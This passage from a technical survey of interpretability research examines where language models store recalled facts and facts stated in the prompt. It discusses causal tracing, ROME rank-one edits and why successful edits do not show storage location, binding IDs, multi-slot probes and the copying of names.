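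A simpler possible explanation is that restoring attention lets the model rebuild the subject's name, which may be enough to restore the answer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that attention gathers the pieces of a word and the MLP combines them. In GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also found that early attention at the subject's last token had a strong effect. The paper attributed this to the model recognising the tokens as one name, and a follow-up test found that attention contributed little to recalling the fact. Nobody has shown that the same holds for Qwen, though Choe and colleagues consider differences in how the models tokenize subjects as a possible cause.

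Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, corrupted the subject and restored the output of one of these MLPs at the final position. This recovered part of the right answer's lead over a wrong one, most strongly at layer 44 of 48 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A single expert accounted for about half of the average recovery there. In Mixtral 8x7B, the selected pair of experts mattered more than the individual expert they tested. They intervened only at the final position, so the results fit a late site like the one in GPT-2 XL but can't show whether these models also use the subject's last token.

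### Whether reading from left to right explains the site

Geva and colleagues give the usual explanation for recall at the subject's last token, which is that only this subject position can attend to the entire name. This explains why a left-to-right model doesn't retrieve Merkel's mother tongue any earlier. If this were the whole explanation, there would be no particular reason to expect recall at the end of the name in a model that can also attend to later tokens.

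Masked diffusion models make this testable. Such a model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps. Every position can attend to every other, so the column for "Angela" can use information from "Merkel" from the first layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran causal tracing on two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and on a left-to-right model of matching size for each. All four models had the same early site at the subject's last token, where the MLPs accounted for most of the effect on the answer.

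The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. The table shows the largest share of the lost probability that restoration recovered at that site. Restoration recovers more when a model is more confident about a fact, so Park and Jo compared facts on which the uncorrupted models were about equally confident.

| Probability of the right answer in the clean run | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B |
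|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 50–60% | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 90–100% | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

Across all confidence levels, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Dream is the less convincing test because its developers started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5, so it may have kept a pattern that Qwen learned from left-to-right training. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. Its site is in the same place, but restoring one vector there recovers much less, which suggests that recall in LLaDA is spread over more positions and layers.

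Left-to-right reading therefore probably explains much of the concentration at the last token, but not all of the preference for it. Even its role in the concentration is uncertain, because the pairs of models also differ in their training. The remaining preference may arise because the last word of an English name is often the most distinctive. "Merkel" narrows down the person far more than "Angela" does. Tracing names whose distinctive word comes first, or names in a language that puts the family name first, would help to separate this explanation from others, but Park and Jo did neither.

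### What "the position of a fact" can mean

The evidence supports this account of the Merkel prompt. In the early layers, the column at "Merkel" assembles the name and gathers information from which later layers can obtain "German". Meanwhile, the column at "is" comes to represent that the answer should be a language. Some layers later, attention combines the two at "is", and from then on changing the vector at "Merkel" hardly affects the answer. On this account, the fact is at "Merkel" in the lower layers and at "is" in the upper ones.

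The order of subject and relation in a prompt changes what each column can do. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the column at "Merkel" could in principle look up only her language. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the relation comes later, so that column has no access to it and can only gather facts that might be useful. The columns for "mother tongue" can then contribute to the recall. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier findings that, when the relation follows the subject, models can also extract the attribute at the relation's tokens and at the final position.

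The experiments also locate different things. Patching the entity's column in an early layer locates the information about who the subject is. Freezing the column shows by which layer it contains enough for the rest of the model to answer. Blocking attention shows in which layers the final position collects that information, and patching the final position shows by which layer the answer is settled. All four results can be correct for the same prompt even though they point to different layers and positions, so a report that a model recalls a fact "at the subject's last token" needs to specify the layers, the wording and the intervention. None of the experiments identifies the weights that store the fact, and their results may not apply to facts that the prompt supplies.

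## Why a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored

Tracing and patching follow activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt. What the model learned in training is in its weights, and an obvious way to look for the weights behind a fact is to change some and see what happens. But if changing one layer makes the model give "French" instead of "German" as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, that does not show that the layer held the fact. Meng and colleagues relied on roughly that inference. After tracing facts to the middle MLPs at the subject's last token, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and took its success there as confirmation that those MLPs store the facts.

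### How a rank-one edit works

An MLP produces its output by multiplying its list of neuron activations, $k$, by a matrix $W$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each key $k$, and it changes this matrix in one layer only. To make Merkel's mother tongue French, it would work as follows:

1. Run short texts that end in "Angela Merkel" through the model and average the neuron activations at the last token. The average, $k_*$, is the key for Merkel.
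2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "French" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Merkel". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Angela Merkel is a", so that she stays otherwise the same.
3. Change the matrix so that the key for Merkel returns the new value:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ records how neuron activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the output for any other key $k$ would change by $(k_* \cdot k)/(k_* \cdot k_*)$ times the change for $k_*$. For example, if this fraction were a tenth for another subject's key, that subject's output would change by a tenth as much as Merkel's, in the same direction. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is a single column times a single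 row.

The edits work well. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL, using CounterFact, a collection of false statements. The new answer became more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits carried over to new wordings best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to layer 15, where the effect measured by tracing had peaked.

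But no step of the procedure involves finding the old fact. Step 2 finds an output that produces the new answer, and step 3 changes the layer so that it produces that output. The edit could succeed even in a layer that had nothing to do with Merkel's mother tongue, provided that later layers still read the column at "Merkel".

### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

If edits succeed because they change the place where a fact is stored, they should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Averages over many facts can't test this, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared edit success with tracing results for each fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and edited each one separately at nine layers. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an edit achieves. Raising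 the probability from 2% to 51%, for instance, scores 50%.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and scores varied more. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they gave the model the same noisy subject that tracing uses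 and trained it to produce the right answer anyway, a task with no practical use.

So tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. There is stronger evidence for the token position, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model accumulates in others, and that many layers could store a given fact although only some do. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit shows that a layer could store a fact, but not that training stored it there.

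### Overriding a fact without erasing it

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way an edit can work in the wrong layer. An MLP has several times more neurons than its output has dimensions, so many directions in the neuron activations must have no effect on the output after multiplication by the output matrix $W$. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum may happen to differ along one such direction, $d$. They may also have the same value along a second direction, $e$, which does affect the output and could change the answer. If the landmarks differ by 4 along $d$, patching along the combination $(d+e)/\sqrt{2}$ also moves the activation by 2 along $e$, and the answer can change. The patch then works through a dormant pathway, which the model never used to tell these landmarks apart.

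In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that patching an MLP's activations along a single direction often switched an answer, for example from Paris to Rome. Patching *all* the neuron activations in the same MLP had a negligible effect, which would be strange if that MLP supplied the fact. They also showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 are nearly equivalent to such a single-direction intervention. When they removed the part of the direction that $W$ maps to zero, the rewrite scores of these interventions fell below 0.001.

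As they point out, an edit is supposed to change the model, so it can still be good if it works by opening a dormant pathway. But its success is then poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

The old fact also tends to survive an edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) undid edits without knowing the edited fact or the original weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, and a ROME edit makes the new answer so prominent that it is mostly in the largest few. Removing only the largest piece restored GPT-2 XL's original next token for 87% of 310 edits. With more pieces removed, the best results were 94% for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. The original answer must still have been recoverable from the remaining weights, but this doesn't show whether it came from the edited matrix or from other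 layers.

### Editing at random places

The same inference is common in research on general behaviours. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness, using Alpaca 7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then added a fixed vector to each selected head's output. This made the answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads had much less effect, often none that was noticeable. On their own, these results suggest that truthfulness resides in the selected heads.

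Wang and Veitch suspected that the edit was poor. The method derives its vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so the edit may be bound to look better at those heads. They replaced it with a trained edit that raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones while changing only the chosen heads' contributions. For comparison, they trained the same kind of edit on the attention outputs of every layer. The trained edit at the 16 selected heads did about as well as the edit to every layer, but it often did just as well at 16 random heads.

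When Wang and Veitch edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of them were each enough to match the full sixteen-head version, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. This suggests that random edits don't succeed only because sixteen heads offer so much freedom. The probe-selected heads kept only a slight advantage in multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers and don't measure what the model would write.

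Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and editing an arbitrary place in a model may nudge it towards truthfulness more easily than towards one specific false fact. The experiment also used only one, fairly old model. Even so, it shows that comparing a place with random ones can mislead if the edits to the random ones are weak. Wang and Veitch argue that a useful claim of localization should at least require that editing the chosen place works better than editing a random one, and that monitoring truthfulness at a few heads requires those heads to be necessary for it.

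### Which layers a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues had shown with a freezing experiment, which they call *locking*, that Merkel's vector needs no updates after layer 9. They then tested directly which of the layers up to layer 9 were necessary.

A second operation, *isolating*, uses the matching prompt about Bill Gates. Suppose the candidate path consists of layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly, skipping the layers below it, and layer 8 receives layer 4's output. At the skipped layers, the subject's position holds the vectors from the Gates prompt, so any other position that attends to it there gets information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need Merkel's vectors at the skipped layers.

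Trying every combination of layers would take too long, so the search is greedy. From the embedding, it makes the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeats this from where it lands. In the Merkel example, a jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English". A jump to layer 4 works, and so does the next one, from 4 to 8. In a second search, the path may end later than the layer that locking found, which can reveal another route to the same answer.

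The results below come from 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model. Path length includes the embedding.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average final layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main path: average length | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average final layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
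| Alternative path: average length | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The model typically needs several layers to get from a name to an answer, so it seems unlikely that one layer stores the whole fact. The evidence for skipping layers comes mostly from Qwen, since two thirds of Llama's main paths skip none. In about a third of prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

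The vector at the end of a path is necessary but often not enough. Replacing it and everything above it with Gates's vectors broke the answer more than 99% of the time on main paths. But keeping only this final vector and using Gates's vectors below it still made the model fail in 44.5% of Llama's cases and 56.1% of Qwen's. Other positions evidently read the subject's column at several depths. In roughly 15% of paths, they needed the right information as early as layer 0, which surprised the researchers because the column contains only the name's embeddings at that point. Other positions may be reading partly the name itself from the column, and the model may do some of the lookup elsewhere.

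Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If the subject's vector has to pass through several transformations, an edit can succeed by disrupting any one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. This is plausible for edits in early layers, but they didn't test it by editing weights. It also doesn't easily explain the successful edits at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, which is far above the depth at which the subject's vector is usually complete in Llama or Qwen. Overriding, perhaps through a dormant pathway, fits such late-layer edits better.

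### Whether the normal run uses the alternative paths

Isolating gives layers inputs they never get in normal use. The alternative paths skip an average of 6.5 layers at a time in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen, so a deep layer may receive a vector that normally exists only near the bottom of the grid. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even common interventions push activations outside their usual range. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers ignore the difference. In other cases it can activate hidden pathways that give the expected answer but that the model doesn't otherwise use.

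Researchers disagree about how often that happens. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models to see whether a test could detect them. The test holds later neurons within the range they show in normal runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. It detected 80% to 94% of the successes that came from planted pathways with individual neurons outside their range. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their range. That is reassuring, but the test detected at most 2.6% of cases in which each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. The tasks were limited to grammatical agreement, pronouns and picking out a name. Liu and Chen did not test factual recall or moving vectors between layers, which is a more drastic step than swapping vectors within a layer.

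As a control, Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the output of the last layer on the path instead of Gates's vectors. Path lengths barely changed, but the alternative paths ended about three to four layers deeper, at layer 17.7 on average in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen. Their depth therefore depends partly on how the skipped layers are filled. The control still feeds early vectors to late layers, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may not use the deeper paths at all in a normal run.

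The weights can thus produce many facts in more than one way, which matters to anyone trying to delete a fact, though it is not known whether the model actually does so. A jump over a layer might also fail only because the next layer can't handle such an unfamiliar input. The skipped layer can then look necessary even if it holds no part of the fact.

### The lookup of athletes' sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid such ambiguities by working out, neuron by neuron, how the weights perform a lookup. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose sports because an athlete's name gives little clue to the answer, so the model has to memorise it.

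The team managed to narrow down the layers, and the result largely matched the three-step route that Geva and colleagues described. After attention has combined the tokens of a name such as "Michael Jordan", MLPs 2 to 6 turn it into a vector from which a linear probe can read the person's sport. The team could disable most of the rest without changing the answer much.

The team failed to explain what happens inside those five MLPs. They tested the hypothesis that certain neurons respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together and output everything the model knows about him. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team replaced neurons one at a time with their values for other athletes and found little correlation between the neurons that mattered for different facts. Patching also showed that the MLPs build on one another's outputs, so the lookup takes more than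 one step.

A second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each name into an arbitrary code, which later MLPs look up. If so, a probe in those early layers should do no better than chance at predicting the sport of athletes it wasn't trained on. Instead, its accuracy rose steadily through those layers. The team thinks a weaker version of the hypothesis may be partly true, but could neither prove nor refute it.

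They gave up after six or seven person-months. In hindsight they found the failure unsurprising, because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help predict that George Brett plays baseball. Memorised facts have little structure in common, and nothing in training pushes the model to arrange them in a way that people can read. Later work, discussed under directions and neurons, has nevertheless found readable neurons behind some facts. The study also had too little data, with 1,500 facts to explain about 50,000 neurons.

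The team suggested treating the early layers as a black box that produces a "multi-token embedding", one vector for the whole name, much as the embedding table produces one vector for each token. Researchers can then study which attributes can be read from that vector and how later layers use them. Work on detokenization found something similar for ordinary words, but the vector for a name also carries facts about whoever or whatever it names. The proposal is based on one kind of fact in one small model, and the team expected it to fit less well where recall takes several steps of reasoning.

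A reader of the post later suggested editing one athlete's sport at a time and seeing which weights changed. Nanda replied that ROME had turned out to insert "louder facts that drown out the old ones". He added that training a model until its answer changes has the same weakness, because it may leave the old fact in place and add something in another layer to cancel it.

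## Where a model keeps facts stated in the text it is reading

A model recalls an athlete's sport using weights that were fixed during training. A fact that first appears in the prompt cannot be in the weights, so the model has to hold it in the activations it computes while reading. Given "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the model also has to link "tall" to Alice and "cool" to Bob, which researchers call the binding problem. If it recorded only which names and attributes appeared, it could not distinguish this text from "Alice is cool. Bob is tall".

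### Properties on their owner's tokens

The simplest solution would be to store each property in the columns of the words that describe the thing it belongs to. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, found early evidence of this in BART and T5, two older models whose encoders let every position attend to every other. One set of texts listed the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe predicted each beaker's final contents from the model's activations at the words that introduced it. The probe was right for about 75% of beakers, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing had changed. With activations from the words for a different beaker, it did barely better than the 32% from always guessing the most common outcome.

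The models also used this information. Li and colleagues took one text that drained the first beaker and another that drained the second, and copied the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the swap, 75% of the instructions that T5 wrote next made sense with both empty, up from 38% before. For BART, the figure rose from 20% to 58%.

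The scheme was less clear-cut in text-adventure games, where the probe scored only 1 to 3 percentage points lower when it read an object's state from the words for some other object. The scheme also can't work in quite the same way in today's left-to-right models. In "Alice is tall", the column for "Alice" receives no information from "tall", so the model has to store the property at "tall" or a later word.

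### Summaries at commas and full stops

A left-to-right model first has a whole clause available at the clause's end. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models make use of this position. They gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which, for example, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends "John feels very", and they compared the model's scores for "nervous" and "excited".

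They then patched in activations from a story with the preferences reversed, while holding the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't shift its attention to other tokens. Patching the whole phrase about each person's preference, including the comma after it, reduced the difference between the two scores by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas, which carry no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37%.

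Punctuation mattered more when the preference was further back. With no extra text between the preference and the rest of the story, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, it had 1.15 times the effect.

Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Deleting the sentiment direction at every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Deleting it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much.

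It is unclear how far this applies to other models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to answer logic puzzles, then set selected activations to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the activations at the full stops and question mark were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. This was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in a Gemma model. Part of the GPT-2 result is unsurprising, because the puzzles end with the question mark and the answer probably comes from that position. Zeroing nearly everything else to test sufficiency is also drastic, so I wouldn't read much into the exact number of layers.

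In most models, the vectors at punctuation marks seem to contain a lot of information about the preceding text, whether or not the model uses it. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that this text is easiest to reconstruct from the vectors at punctuation marks and at words such as "the", and hardest from the vectors at nouns. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a stricter test on seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained a separate network to write out a sentence from only the vector at its full stop. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes at any layer tested. Any of the nouns could take either role, so the network had to recover who helped whom. It also reproduced, word for word, most lists of three to five nouns and typically more than half of a set of complicated sentences.

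The full stop's vector seems to record word order more than grammar. The researchers tried to rebuild it from the words of the complicated sentences, labelling each word either by its distance from both ends of the sentence or by its grammatical role. Labelling by distance worked much better. But these tests used a newly trained network to read the vector, and the researchers acknowledge that its success doesn't show that the language model reads its own full stops in this way.

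### Binding by order

A model could also bind a name to a property by giving both the same mark while keeping them in separate columns. Feng and Steinhardt (*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, 2023) gave models passages stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to use the passage to connect Bob with Thailand, then recall Thailand's capital from its weights.

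They proposed that the vectors at a name $e$ and a country $a$ in the $k$-th pair are sums of two parts:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the particular name or country. The $b$ terms, called binding IDs, depend only on which pair the name or country belongs to. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding ID matches his.

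If this is right, adding and subtracting suitable vectors should change which name is bound to which country. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the first and second binding IDs for countries, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ (they count from zero). They added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". LLaMA 30B then treated Alice as living in Thailand and Bob as living in France, and its accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the binding IDs of the names had the same effect. When they swapped the IDs of both names and countries, the changes cancelled out and accuracy stayed at 97% or more. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

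When the researchers changed the position information so that the two names traded places, the answers hardly changed, so the mark isn't simply the token's place in the sequence. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies the mark with order of mention, roughly "first entity" or "second entity", and finds that changing the mark changes the binding. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can use such marks to retrieve information. One copy of the mark sits with the information and serves as an address. Another copy reaches the column where the model needs the information and serves as a pointer. An attention head matches the two and brings the information to that column.

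Using order to find a fact works well for two or three pairs but poorly for long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". In a list of twenty groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on order for the first and last groups. In the middle, order alone explained only about 20% of its answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model tracked position there only roughly.

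Two other mechanisms make up for this. To answer "What does Ann love?", the model can look for the column that contains information about Ann, which is at "pie". "Who loves pie?" is harder because "Ann" comes before "pie", so the column at "Ann" can't contain "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the model first obtains a pointer to that particular "Ann" and then follows it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple formula that combines all three mechanisms scored about 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities. A formula that used only order scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

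Real texts also give each person several properties. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used passages in which, for instance, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the vectors at the city names formed something like a grid, with one direction for the person's number and another for the relation's number. "Berlin" belongs in the cell for person 2, relation 2. When Dai and colleagues moved its vector around this plane, the score of "Berlin" as the answer was highest in its own cell and declined smoothly away from the centre. Readers could easily follow this numbering scheme, though they wouldn't think of the numbers as part of the sentence.

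### Two characters at one position

All of these schemes could work if each column described only one entity at a time. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether a single column can describe two at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each introducing eight characters, with four sentences about each character. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They saved the vector at each full stop from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3 32B, and trained a probe on these vectors to predict the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

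An ordinary probe would be of little use here. At the end of Bob's description, it should answer "cool" for Bob and "tall" for Alice, but it sees the same vector in both cases. The multi-slot probe therefore contains several classifiers, called slots, and learns which to use for which character. For character $e$ at position $t$, it computes

$$p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h_t).$$

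Here $h_t$ is the vector at the full stop, and slot $k$ scores every trait with the matrix $W_k$. The weights $\alpha$ determine how much each slot counts and depend on the character through $R_e$. All characters share the same slots, and training does not specify what any slot should represent.

With four slots, one slot read the trait of whichever character was being described, and another read the trait of the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. At the full stops in Bob's description, the current-entity slot gives "cool" and the prior-entity slot gives "tall". At the full stops in the next character's description, the prior-entity slot gives "cool".

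The two slots read almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights. The vector for "this character is tall" therefore differs from the vector for "the previous character was tall", so a probe trained on one could easily miss the other.

The probe's overall accuracy rose from 29.7% with one slot to 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. These figures are low because they include characters from many sentences back. A probe that read the current and previous characters perfectly and guessed the rest at random would score about 46%, so the two-slot probe did about as well as it could be expected to. Traits of characters further back were harder to read, except those of the first character, which remained readable deep into the text. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B showed similar gains from a second slot.

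The slots also appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Which slot the model used depended on who had just been described, not on who was speaking.

### What the model uses each slot for

Bogdan and Lindsey then ran four experiments, with 200 prompts each, to test whether the model uses this information. The prompts contained shorter lists, of six characters with one trait each. In the examples below, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny and David is brave, in that order.

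One question was "Who came after Alice?" The researchers made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They then copied only the columns for "Bob is cool" and "David is brave" from the second list into the first. Those columns have the same words in both lists and differ mainly in what they contain about the previous character. The patch moved the model's answer from Bob towards David. The effect was larger for the vectors that determine where attention heads look than for the vectors the heads copy from there. This suggests that the model finds Bob by looking for a column marked "the previous character was Alice".

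Another prompt asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Patching would have been misleading here, because a column copied from a list with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there was one. The researchers instead estimated a direction for each trait in the prior-entity slot. At "cool", they subtracted the direction for "the previous character was tall" and added the one for "the previous character was uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and reversing the change made it less likely. The intervention worked when they changed the input to the MLPs, but not when they changed what attention heads read from the column. The MLPs at Bob's position therefore seem to compare the two characters.

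Direct questions gave a different result. When the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, changing Alice's own columns from "funny" to "tall" pushed it towards "yes". Changing the information about Alice in Bob's columns had almost no effect. The model also did not use the prior-entity slot to complete "The tall character is named". In that test, which swapped Alice's and Carol's traits, patching their own columns changed the answer, but patching the columns of the characters after them did not.

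The prior-entity slot thus holds information that the model uses for some tasks but not for others. A probe can read "tall" at Bob's full stop, and the model uses that information to compare Alice with Bob but ignores it when asked whether anyone is tall. Any claim that the model uses the information therefore has to specify the task. The patches that changed Bob's columns also left Alice's intact, so the tests can't rule out that the model would fall back on the copy in Bob's columns if the original in Alice's were missing.

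Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, likewise conclude that a model rereads such facts from where the text stated them instead of carrying them along permanently. In their prompts, for instance, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, and the text ends with "Consider the cup." In Qwen2.5 3B, probes could read both colours at the final "cup", but less well when more text separated that word from the description. At most four directions controlled whether the model gave the real colour or the painted one.

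### Two statements that share a word

Usually a model can manage without a general-purpose prior-entity slot, because each statement has columns of its own. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for sentences in which that is not so:

> Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks.

Most readers would work out after a moment's thought that Bob prepares drinks. The sentence is awkward for a left-to-right model because, when the model reaches "Alice prepares", it hasn't yet read what she prepares. The word "food" completes both "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food", so the column at "food" is the natural place to keep both facts.

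It isn't enough for that column to record who and what came up. Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming are all connected with food, and all four are connected with drinks as well. Only the pairings differ:

| | Food | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares | Alice | Bob |
| Consumes | Bob | Alice |

The researchers gave each model 400 such prompts and had it complete an answer such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with a single word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model could reach 75% by keeping one of the two statements for each object and guessing the other, so only scores above 75% count as success. Qwen3 32B scored barely above 50%. Much larger models, including Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the newest models, mostly succeeded.

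Most models were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has only one "food" but lets the model complete the statements at two different names. It is therefore unlikely that they failed simply because they couldn't handle two people and two objects. However, the original construction is rarer in ordinary writing, and unfamiliarity could explain some of the errors.

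Nobody outside the companies can inspect how Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro do it. They might store each pairing as a unit, such as "Alice prepares", or use separate slots for the two statements. They might also avoid the problem by storing one statement at "food" and the other at the full stop. The test required an immediate answer, but a model that reasons in writing can first restate the sentence as two simple ones, which gives each statement its own columns.

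### Copying a name from the prompt

The tests on lists suggest that models answer direct questions from the owner's own columns. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (September 2026), He, Liu and colleagues examined an even simpler task. They prompted Qwen3 8B with statements such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", then asked for the friend's name. They used 100 names and five kinds of prompt, and controlled which positions could attend to the name in each layer.

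The model copied the name almost entirely in the second half of its 36 layers. When only a window of layers in the first half could take information from the name, the model never produced it. Two groups of later layers did most of the copying, one just past the middle and one near the end, and the layers between them contributed little.

He and colleagues then tested whether the other words in the prompt, which they call context tokens, store the name. If so, the model should be able to answer from these words alone. The researchers stopped the final position from taking anything from the name itself but let it read everything else. Almost every answer was then wrong.

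But the context tokens also mattered. In the reverse experiment, the final position could read the name, but the context tokens could not. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". It seemed to have identified the person without being able to reproduce the exact tokens, much like the models that lost their token induction heads in the work of Feucht and colleagues. In two of the five kinds of prompt, it often gave a wrong name or no name. For example, when asked to pick the person from a list that contained "mouse" and "Nobel", it answered "Mouse".

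In those two kinds of prompt, the final position attended much less to the name than before. When the researchers restored that attention, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. Letting the context tokens attend to the name in just two early layers, 5 and 6, also helped substantially. So the context tokens help direct attention to the name, but generally don't store it.

In one apparent exception, adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" let the model give the right name more often when it couldn't read the name directly, though most answers were still wrong. A false description didn't help, and "a human" hardly did. He and colleagues take this to mean that a description can store a name if it is true and closely associated with the person. They argue that the model can't just be guessing, because "a physicist" also fits Newton. I find this unconvincing, since Einstein is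 the physicist most people would guess first, and guessing would produce the same pattern across the three descriptions.

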